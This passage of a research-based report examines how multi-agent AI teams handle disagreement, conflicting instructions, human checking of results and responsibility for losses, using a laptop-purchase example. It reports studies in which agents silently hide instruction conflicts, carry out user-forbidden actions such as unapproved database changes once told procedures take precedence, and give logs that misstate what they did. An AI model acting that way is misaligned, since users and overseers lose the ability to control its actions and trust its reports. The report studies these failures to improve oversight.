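Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers reduces the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on true and false claims. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. That share would probably be lower in ordinary work, because the test paired each true claim with a false one. In one analysis of the models' internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In a second analysis, that rate rose slightly.

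*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Groups of models selected by a measure of how differently they produce answers gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, but on that test the selected groups also left 5.5 more unanswered. Choosing models for measured differences therefore seems to help somewhat, though simply choosing different brands may not.

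*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) points out that voting also ignores what each agent knows. If the laptop agents voted on X's price, the price agent, the analyst and the reviewer would outvote the terms agent three to one. But the analyst and the reviewer got their figure from the price agent through the orchestrator's summary, so all three votes for 900 euros would rest on the price agent's reading of a single quote.

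### Debate

In a debate, each agent first gives an answer with its reasons. The agents then read one another's answers and may revise their own. After a fixed number of rounds, the team votes or adopts the answer the agents have converged on. Unlike voting, debate lets agents pass on missing facts; for example, the terms agent could have told the analyst about the tax.

Agents may also give in without a good reason. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B debated questions from four tests. In an ordinary debate, agents that were right but in the minority adopted the majority's wrong answer in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the test. Agents in a wrong minority adopted the right answer more often, in 65% to 79% of cases, so conforming also corrected errors. The paper's method, which adjusts the relationships between the debaters during the debate,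 reduced switches from right to wrong to between 12.5% and 18.3%.

A change of answer is weak evidence that an argument was persuasive. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents exam questions on which they had disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, agents changed their own in 37% of cases. In cases where an agent kept its answer in this control, it adopted another agent's answer 29.3% of the time when shown the others' positions. When one of the others had the right answer, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones. Discouraging switching reduced both kinds and did not detectably improve accuracy.

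Agents can also agree less than their stated consensus suggests. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after they had given in to a majority, and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer. When Qwen3.5-4B could no longer see its earlier answer, the share of cases in which it gave in rose from 8% to 89%. A team should therefore record every agent's first answer before the debate starts and keep it visible during the debate.

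Much of the benefit credited to debate may come from having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions. One agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, and a majority vote among several agents raised this to 76.9%. The paper concludes that voting accounts for most of the gains seen in debates.

### Five teams and 100 forecasts

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) compared ways of combining agents' forecasts. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated the probability of each of 100 events listed on prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. All the events were decided after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web.

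In one team, three agents made independent estimates and software averaged them. In the debate team, three agents criticised one another's estimates over two rounds. In the consensus team, three agents revised their estimates until they nearly agreed or had completed three rounds. In another team, an orchestrator combined the work of three specialists. In the last, a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster worked in sequence, each building on the previous agent's output.

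The table shows the three events the teams disagreed on most, all of which happened. The error score is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome over all the events, so lower is better.

| Team | Oil price target | Film award nomination | Football result | Error score | Cost per event |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Sequence | 85% | 83–87% | 25% | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent average | 58% | 83–87% | 50% | 0.159 | $0.10 |
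| Orchestrator | 55% | 83–87% | 50% | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 12% | 83–87% | 50% | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 15% | 35% | 50% | 0.181 | $0.10 |

On the oil price, the two teams whose agents revised their estimates together ended up confident in the wrong answer, while the other three leaned toward the right one. The paper interprets this as peer critique suppressing a correct minority view. That is plausible, but the paper relies on the teams' final estimates, which do not show which agent yielded or why.

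On the football result, four teams stayed at 50% because they had no useful information, but the sequence reached 25%. This is the false confidence described in the section on noticing failures.

Each of these failures is a single event, and the sequence had the best error score overall. No difference between teams remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The study is therefore better evidence of what such failures look like than of which arrangement to choose. For a user who wants a forecast, averaging independent estimates is a sensible first choice because it scored nearly as well as the sequence and cost less than a third as much.

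### A judge agent

A judge agent receives the question, the competing positions and their evidence, then picks one position or writes its own and gives its reasons. This always produces an answer, and it suits cases where the arguments differ in quality, because a vote would count them equally. In many teams the orchestrator does this job without being called a judge.

Like any other checker, the judge may share the other agents' blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges preferred text written by their own model. In the forecasting study, the orchestrator acted somewhat like a judge of its three specialists, and it did no better than a plain average that cost about a third as much.

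A judge that read only the orchestrator's summary of the laptop offers would not see that the workers disagreed, so it needs their original reports and the quotes. The user should also see the losing position, because a verdict alone looks the same as a unanimous answer.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. The user or the software separately asks the judge whether a claim and its opposite are true, such as "X's quoted price includes tax" and "X's quoted price excludes tax". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But passing the check proves little, because a judge can pass while being wrong about both claims.

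### Fixed priority and conflicting instructions

The user or developer can set a fixed priority in advance by ranking the sources of instructions, such as the firm's rules, the user's request, the orchestrator's messages and text found on websites. Each instruction carries a label showing its source. When two instructions conflict, the agent follows the one from the higher-ranked source and still obeys the other wherever they are compatible.

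Agents do not follow such rankings reliably. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families in October 2026. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the 1,080 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario contained conflicting instructions, such as two naming styles for the same data field. The models gave 1,887,356 replies. Even with only two explicitly numbered priorities, every model followed the ranking in less than 95% of its usable replies. Most of the Qwen models did better when allowed to reason before answering.

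The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. In the tests with two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one instruction flagged the conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues searched for such replies using fixed keywords, so they may have missed some unusual wordings, but even a large undercount would probably not change the conclusion.

A model can recognize a conflict between instructions without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with contradictory requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences and at least ten. When asked directly whether a task contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed conflicts and false alarms, and GPT-4o scored 84.9. When given a task with one or two conflicts but not asked about them, GPT-4o wrote the text without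 comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, either asking the user what to do (36%) or making the choice itself and telling the user (9%).

Users also cannot use the order of conflicting instructions to predict which one a model will follow. In a study by He and colleagues, models more often followed the requirement that came later in the instruction. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The tasks and models differed between the studies, so both results may be correct.

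A priority rule can also make an agent carry out actions that a user has forbidden. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three open-weight models in 52 scenarios where users' saved preferences conflicted with developers' written procedures. In 89% of the 1,383 runs, the agent did not disclose the contradiction. In some scenarios, the procedure required an action that the user had forbidden, such as changing a database without approval. GPT-OSS-20B respected the prohibition in 72% of these runs, but after Pandey added a general rule that the procedures take precedence, it carried out the forbidden action in 90%. Any ranking should therefore include an exception that makes the agent stop and ask when any legitimate source forbids an action that nobody can undo.

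All three studies tested single agents, so their percentages do not show how often a team hides a conflict. The finding still matters for teams because their agents receive instructions from more places and evidence of a conflict is easier to lose. Suppose the analyst's standing instructions require prices with tax, but the orchestrator's message tells it to compare the prices in the summary. If the analyst follows the message without comment, neither the spreadsheet sent to the reviewer nor the recommendation sent to the user will show the conflict. A person working with one agent wrote most of its instructions or could reread them, but the firm's user never saw the orchestrator's message. Each brief should require the agent to report any instruction it did not follow, in a separate field that the orchestrator passes on unchanged.

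### The disagreement notice

When a disagreement does reach the user, they need enough information to decide without rereading the whole trace. A notice should contain the question, each position with its evidence, what depends on the answer, what the agents will do by default, and the deadline. For the two laptop prices, it could look like this:

| Part | Notice sent at 10:44 |
| :- | :- |
| Question | What does one laptop from vendor X cost the firm, including tax? |
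| Position 1 | €900. Source: price agent, from X's quote. The agent's report does not mention tax. |
| Position 2 | €1,080. Source: terms agent, from X's conditions, which add 20% tax. |
| What depends on it | The choice of vendor. Y costs €1,000 with tax. For 40 laptops, X is €4,000 cheaper than Y at €900 and €3,200 more expensive at €1,080. |
| Default | The analyst uses €1,080, because the firm cannot reclaim tax. Nobody places an order. |
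| Deadline | 11:00, when the orchestrator writes its recommendation. Without an answer, the recommendation will list the price as unconfirmed. |

The question is about the cost including tax because "Which price is right?" would have no good answer. The evidence consists of documents the user can open. The notice leaves out how many agents support each figure because a line such as "three agents say €900" would be true but misleading.

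The default should be the choice that does the least damage if wrong. Here, using the higher price might make the firm overlook a cheaper offer, but the user can still correct that before ordering. The deadline should fall before the next step that relies on the answer. If the user hasn't replied by then, that should never count as approval to spend money.

### When to involve the user

Showing every disagreement would soon overwhelm the user. Even good advisers normally disagree at times, and agents told to look for conflicts also report some that don't exist. When He and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ask about contradictions, it asked in 96% of the tasks that had one and 40% of those that had none. If one task in ten contained a real conflict, 100 tasks would produce about 46 questions, 36 of them unnecessary. The user would start to ignore the questions long before the hundredth task,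 though newer models may well do better.

An orchestrator that hides all dissent can also make users more likely to give up a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict strangers' incomes, criminal reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. The advisers were simple statistical models whose explanations GPT-4o had put into words. When three advisers unanimously contradicted a person's correct answer about income, the person kept it only 21% of the time. When one of the three dissented from the wrong majority, the person kept it 60% of the time.

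People also rejected good advice more often when advisers disagreed. On the same task, they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, and 46% of the time when one dissented. When five advisers split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy. The researchers did not assign the splits at random, so some of these differences may arise because advisers disagree more often about hard cases. The results are still a good reason to show users the evidence behind a dissent, because a vote count alone does little to help them judge it.

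The firm can decide which disagreements to show the user by checking whether they would change the decision. Vendor X is the cheaper choice if its price with tax is below 1,000 euros. If two agents reported prices with tax of 940 and 945 euros, the total would differ by 200 euros, but the firm would buy from X either way. The figures 900 and 1,080 are on opposite sides of the 1,000 euro limit, so the user should hear about them. The same test works for forecasts. If the firm accepts up to a 20% risk of late delivery, estimates of 5% and 15% lead to the same decision, while 15% and 40% do not.

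This suggests four levels of escalation. The limit of 500 euros is an example that the firm would set for itself:

| Level | When it applies | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Log only | The recommendation stays the same and the total changes by less than €500 | X costs €940 or €945 with tax |
| Notice, work continues | The answer could change the recommendation or move the total by €500 or more, and there is a safe default | X costs €900 or €1,080 |
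| Question, dependent work waits | The agents disagree about what the user prefers, or about instructions with no stated order, and the answer affects the result | A longer warranty or a lower price |
| Immediate interruption, action on hold | An agent is about to do something that nobody can undo, or a source forbids what another requires | One agent wants to order today, but the firm's rules require approval |

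A serious warning should reach the user even if only one agent raises it. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping such a warning visible when the system reconciles the agents' answers into one. If four agents recommend vendor X and one reports a recall of its batteries, the majority is little evidence that the batteries are safe.

These levels are a reasoned starting point, and the firm will have to adjust them. Software should apply them to the workers' own reports so that the orchestrator cannot drop a notice. It should also combine disagreements that have the same cause. For example, if the missing tax leads to differences in price, total and recommended vendor, the user should get one notice. After each job, the user can read a few of the logged disagreements and lower the limit if any should have come up sooner.

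## Checking the combined result before accepting it

When the agents finish, the orchestrator delivers one combined result, and the user must decide whether to accept it. Mistakes missed at this point tend to stay. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten current coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before, and never told them whether their work was right. On average, the finished program passed all the hidden tests in only 51% of the series. After an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often, and agents later fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures. Once the agents' code had passed an outside check, however, later requests that built on it succeeded almost as often as those that built on code written by people.

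### How correct parts make a wrong whole

The simplest cause is a mismatch of units, such as the laptop prices with and without tax. Mixing monthly with yearly fees, or working days with calendar days, can cause the same problem. Similar mismatches occur in software. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests coding agents on programs that grow in stages, reports 228 failures in which an agent's code would not compile together with the hidden tests. In 61.4% of them, the pieces did not fit together, for example because a function was missing or returned the wrong type of value.

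Several agents can also complete their assigned work and still leave part of the request unresolved, as *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing failed runs, points out. If the firm wanted the laptops delivered to two offices, the price agent might quote the laptops and the terms agent might list the delivery conditions, but neither would work out the delivery cost.

The hardest faults to see are assumptions that no agent is responsible for checking. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four specialist agents that forecast which sector would produce the largest stock market launch by a US AI startup in 2026. Each agent saw only its own sector and estimated the probability that that sector would win. Exactly one of the four sectors had to win, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 250%. Each estimate could look sensible by itself, and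 no agent knew that the four sectors were the only possibilities.

Asking another language model to combine such estimates did not solve the problem, nor did telling the specialists about the other options. A simple calculation did better. It looks for the nearest set of estimates that adds up correctly, which in this case means lowering each one by about the same amount:

(250% − 100%) ÷ 4 = 37.5 percentage points

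This makes the estimates consistent, but it cannot show which specialist was too confident. Kotawala also proves that checking each part separately is enough only if no rule connects the parts. The laptop comparison has such a rule, because the prices must either both include tax or both exclude it.

### The order of the checks

The user should first compare the result with the original request, because this takes little time and a result that answers the wrong question needs no further checking. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewing agent without an outside specification can only check the work against itself, and the same is true of a person who has forgotten what they asked for. The user can reuse the list of conditions from the planning stage, which is safer than writing one while reading the result. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of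 Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that when a language model wrote its criteria and scored the work in one step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. They now have the model write the criteria from the task alone.

Next, the user can check each point where one agent's work is combined with another's, asking whether both parts use the same units, dates and scope, and whether any requirement is missing from both. In the laptop recommendation, the only such point that matters is the subtraction of X's total from Y's.

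The third check traces a sample of claims to their sources. Reading everything would waste time. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in an average run were needed to verify the answer. But a purely random sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose a report contains 20 claims, two of them wrong, and the user checks five at random:

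chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 45%

The user should first check the claims that could change the decision, then a random sample of the rest. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to grade each claim, based on whether the evidence in the trace supports it directly, supports it weakly, contradicts it or is missing.

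Finally, the user reads the riskiest steps in detail. In 2,790 runs by research agents, Wang and colleagues found that the agents searched often but seldom made errors doing so, while they had much higher error rates when making decisions and writing the final answer. Even among runs with a correct final answer, 36.9% contained a harmful error. Rosset and colleagues also check the whole record once for actions that nobody requested, such as adding a warranty to a purchase. In the laptop case, the steps to read are the orchestrator's summary, the analyst's comparison and any message to a vendor.

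### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

A person who follows this order may still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They reviewed Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that works through a web browser much as a person would and can also run code and edit files.

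In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the agent's standard display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Participants could change the plan and try again. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the appetizer list, and ten of twelve at the aquarium calculation.

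The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items but the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log.

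For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used these to judge finished runs:

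| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Specification |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correctly when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The flowchart encourages this mistake because every box in it can be sensible even if the agent carried out a step badly. However, each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

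In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. When a participant selected a requirement or an assumption, the new interface jumped to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this interface and four with a version of the standard display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New interface |
| :- | -: | -: |
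| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Participants missed 11 wrong answers with each display, and the small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the standard display. They found errors 15% faster with the new interface, but were noticeably more confident when they missed one. With so few people, the true effect on speed could be zero, and the true gain in accuracy could be moderate.

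The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got one. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 14 people at a university. Their tool reopens the web pages behind an answer with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Correctly completed tasks took an average of 130 seconds with the tool, compared with 168 without it. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. So far, there is stronger evidence that better displays make checking faster than that they make it more accurate.

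### From one agent to a team

Participants in these studies checked a single record of one agent's work, and the runs in the later two Microsoft studies used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-5. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many errors users of today's teams miss. People who use teams probably also tend to trust a reasonable process, and a team may strengthen that tendency. A flowchart of the laptop purchase would show that agents collected quotes, read the conditions, compared the offers and reviewed the comparison. The review step would make the process look safer, even though the reviewer checked only the arithmetic.

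Lists of assumptions may work less well for teams. A single agent can list the assumptions it knows it has made. In a team, an assumption may arise only when the orchestrator combines two reports, so it will not be on any worker's list. The price agent, for example, only copied X's quote and did not assume that the price included tax. Somebody therefore also has to write down the assumptions made in combining the reports. However, a team's workers leave separate reports, which software can compare for contradictions.

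Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a tension between overview and detail that is likely to be greater with several agents. Users need detail to find an error, but a full log is exhausting to read and a short summary can hide the error. Participants liked the full log least, yet those who were asked ranked it best for checking. The specification gave them the clearest overview but separated the facts from the order of events. They went back to the full log eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary.

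The researchers propose a short overview in which every line links to the relevant detail. For a team of agents, a line that compares two contributions should open both side by side. It should also distinguish information the agents did not find from information that contradicts a requirement. One participant praised the specification for showing what the agent could not find, which the other two summaries left out.

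### When the user's idea of "correct" changes

Some of the disagreement about results came from the participants themselves. Several changed their goal after seeing what the agent produced, for example by ordering more food once they saw the menu. One received five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Aquarium prices varied from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. None of them was wrong, because the request did not specify which price to use.

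Users can learn what they want by looking at a result, and a checking procedure should allow for this. But a user who adjusts the standard without noticing can also excuse an error. Keeping the original list of requirements and adding each change as a new line, with the time and reason, helps the user tell whether the agents failed to do what they were asked or need a new brief. The firm might reasonably accept a shorter warranty after seeing the offers, but it should not accept a price that excludes tax just because the rest of the recommendation looks good.

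### People, tests and reviewing agents

Users can leave some of the checking to automated tests, which are fast and apply the same standard every time but cover only what somebody thought to test. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares tests with the judgment of four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some did not solve the problem, while others were merely badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback.

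Tests that an agent writes for its own work are particularly weak evidence. *FeatureArc* compared attempts at the same stage of a task. Hidden tests confirmed the new feature in 52.9% of cases when the agent's own final tests had passed and in 47.9% when they had failed. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains how this can happen. If an agent misunderstands the request, its tests confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent can write better tests only if it does not pick up the same mistake, for example from the first agent's code or explanations.

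Reviewing agents have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 changes to public software projects, each with a known bug. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Human reviewers had caught 50%, and people and the agent together would have caught 82.1%. The human figure doesn't measure skill, because the researchers took half of the bugs from those that reviewers had found and half from those they had missed. The agents did worse on large changes of mixed kinds and on bugs that were not visible in the change itself. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's own code, though results might differ at another company.

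Other tests give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the strongest reviewing agent found only about a third of known defects. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether finished code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who measured whether an agent mentioned a real bug but not how many false alarms it raised. An agent may be good at listing possible problems and still be bad at deciding whether to accept the work.

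Rosset and colleagues built an automated verifier for computer-use agents that agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On two sets of runs, it approved only 1% and 8% of the runs people had judged failures, but it also rejected about a third of the successful ones. When people saw its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier is therefore more useful for finding overlooked problems than for making the final decision.

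*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers altogether, because people approve agents' work when it looks right and passes its tests. The Microsoft studies support this description of how people behave. They do not support removing people, because human and automated reviewers miss different things, and the user may know conditions that nobody wrote down. A sensible division of the laptop check would be:

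| Checker | Best suited to | Main weakness | Task in the laptop case |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Automated test | Rules that somebody can state exactly | Covers only the rules somebody thought of | Reject any price without a tax status |
| Second agent | Reading every source and listing possible problems | Can repeat the first agent's mistake or raise false alarms | Open both quotes and list all extra costs |
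| User | Judging whether the result serves its purpose | May trust a plausible process | Confirm the requirements and decide |

The second agent should receive the quotes and the original request, but not the analyst's explanation.

### The acceptance sheet

The user can bring these checks together on one page. The sheet for the laptops begins with the recommendation to buy 40 laptops from X for 36,000 euros, 4,000 euros less than from Y. The third column shows what the user sees when the sheet arrives, and the last column what the user finds by checking:

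| Part | Line | On arrival | After checking |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Requirements | 40 laptops | Met | Both totals are for 40 |
| | Lowest cost including tax, which the firm cannot reclaim | Tax status of X's price missing | X's quote excludes tax: X costs €43,200, Y €40,000 |
| | No order without approval | Met | The log contains no order |
| Assumptions | Both prices are on the same basis | No agent checked this | False |
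| | Delivery within six weeks is acceptable | The user has not answered | Acceptable |
| Open disagreements | X costs €900 or €1,080 | Two workers' reports differ | €900 without tax, €1,080 with it |
| Unverified claims | X is €4,000 cheaper | Arithmetic checked, prices not | X is €3,200 more expensive |
| | X can deliver within six weeks | Based only on X's conditions | Y's delivery date matters instead |

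The second requirement exposes the tax error. It comes from the user's original request, so it would be on the sheet even if every agent had overlooked the tax, and nobody can mark it as met until it is clear whether each price includes tax. The line about the disagreement also exposes the error, but only because the terms agent happened to calculate the price with tax. That line would have been empty if the orchestrator had filled in the sheet from its own summary.

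The requirements should therefore come from the list the user wrote in advance. Software can collect the assumptions, disagreements and unsourced claims from the workers' reports, and the second agent can attach the relevant passages from the quotes.

Nobody has tested this sheet with users, and it resembles the interface that made people more confident in wrong answers. To reduce that risk, the sheet should highlight lines without evidence, as one participant in the Microsoft studies suggested for unverified requirements. An agent's own report should never be enough to mark a line as met. The user should open the source for any line that could change the decision, which for the laptops means opening two quotes.

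The user then rejects the recommendation and sends it back with the reason. Finding out which agent caused the error can wait until the purchase is on hold. Even a brief rejection helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that a check had failed and allowed one repair, the share of series that ended with a fully working program rose from 51% to 59%. But with the repairs, the share of series in which something that had worked before broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The corrected recommendation therefore needs a new sheet that also covers the lines already marked as met.

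## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose the user, the firm's purchasing manager, had accepted the recommendation, and the firm had bought the laptops from vendor X. It would have paid 43,200 euros, 3,200 more than vendor Y charged. The question "who was responsible?" can then mean four different things:

| Sense | Question | Answer in the laptop case |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Cause | Which agent's action led to the loss? | The orchestrator, which dropped the tax note |
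| Duty | Which agent had the job of preventing it? | The reviewer, if its brief was to confirm that both prices include tax |
| Accountability | Which person or firm has to explain the outcome and put it right? | The purchasing manager, who approved the order |
| Legal liability | Who does the law require to pay? | The firm, which owes X the full price |

The firm can use the trace and the briefs to establish cause and duty, which helps it repair the system, but these records don't determine who pays. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person under American liability law, so nobody can sue it and it cannot compensate anyone. Even if everyone agrees that the orchestrator was at fault, the firm has still lost 3,200 euros. X stated the tax in its conditions, so the firm probably has no claim against X. It might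 have one against the company that sold it the agents, depending on the contract and local law.

The answers depend on the facts. If the reviewer's brief covered only arithmetic, the fault lay in a plan that a person approved. If an agent had placed the order itself, the firm might also ask whether the contract was valid. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* treats the validity of such contracts as one of two central legal questions about agents in the EU.

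Legal liability can also differ sharply from a party's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from A alone.

### The user who delegates

One view is that people who hand over a job stay answerable for it, as managers do for work they give to staff. The purchasing manager chose to use agents, knew that the firm could not reclaim tax and had the final say over the order. Vendors also describe the user's position this way. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, quotes OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, which assured users that "you're always in control". A practical advantage of this view is that a particular person always has to answer for the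 outcome.

The person with the final say may still be unable to judge the result. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the people who designed the system. A manager would be in this position if they had five minutes to decide based on a one-page recommendation and a note that a reviewer had approved it. Even attentive reviewers often miss agents' errors.

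Teams of agents may increase this risk. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), an orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of its workers' reasoning, while a worker controls its own task but lacks the wider context. Neither is clearly responsible, so the human operator may end up with all the responsibility.

People who hold the user responsible can reply that being answerable is not the same as being guilty. The firm can require the manager to explain the purchase and correct it without blaming them or making them pay. This reply is good only if the firm still makes that distinction when money is missing.

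### Developers and deployers

Others argue that responsibility should follow control. Developers decide what a system shows its user and what its orchestrator may leave out. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, decide who supervises them and how much time that person gets. Passi and Singh therefore want developers and deployers to share responsibility for oversight with the user. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes calculating each party's share of responsibility from the record of the agents' steps. In its example of an agent that navigates websites, the developer bears some responsibility for releasing the agent without checking how its steps worked together. The user's share is negligible unless the user authorised the action or knew of the risk.

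Nguyen and colleagues give two legal arguments for holding the company behind an AI system liable, without fully endorsing either. If the law treats an agent like an employee, the employer is liable for the employee's entire share of the fault and cannot avoid this by citing the agent's "autonomy". If the law treats it like a product, strict liability can make the producer pay without proof of negligence, and the producer can buy insurance and spread the cost among its customers.

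In the laptop case, if the agents are like staff, the firm bears the loss as their employer. If they are a product, the loss could fall on the company that sold them. Nguyen and colleagues report that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. But product liability is mainly meant for injuries and damaged property, so it is unlikely to help a firm that has only paid too much.

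A developer could object that it had no way of knowing that this firm cannot reclaim tax, while the firm knew and also controlled the briefs. If developers had to pay for every bad purchase, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. But several parties can each control part of the outcome, so they can share responsibility. The developer could answer for a display that hid the terms agent's report, the firm for the reviewer's brief, and the manager for not opening an available quote. Dividing the loss in euros is harder, because the proposed calculation needs agreed weights for each kind of duty, and the firm and its vendor probably haven't agreed on any.

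### The responsibility gap

A third position is that sometimes nobody deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. Blaming a person is fair only if they could have foreseen or controlled what happened, and some AI systems behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict. Teams of agents seem to widen the gap, because a bad result can come from the way several agents' work combines. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique and logical end.

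However, people can foresee a type of failure without predicting each instance. Nobody could have known that the orchestrator would drop a tax note at 10:42, but summaries often lose details, so the firm could have required every price to include tax. Passi and Singh regard failure as an ordinary part of working with agents that organisations should plan for. People can answer for deciding to run agents without such a plan.

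Someone who argues that there is a responsibility gap can still point to cases where everyone took reasonable precautions and a rare failure happened anyway. Blaming anyone would then be unfair, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Strict liability assigns it without finding anyone at fault.

In the laptop case, the manager, the orchestrator's developer and whoever wrote the reviewer's brief could each have prevented the loss, so there are too many candidates for blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) cite Kiener's term for this, "responsibility abundance", in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*.

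### How people assign blame

In experiments, people tended to blame a human more when the human's partner was an AI, though the blame may not belong there. Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies in which 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loans. The description didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that member themselves. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to act differently. They did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four and is consistent with the idea of moral crumple zones.

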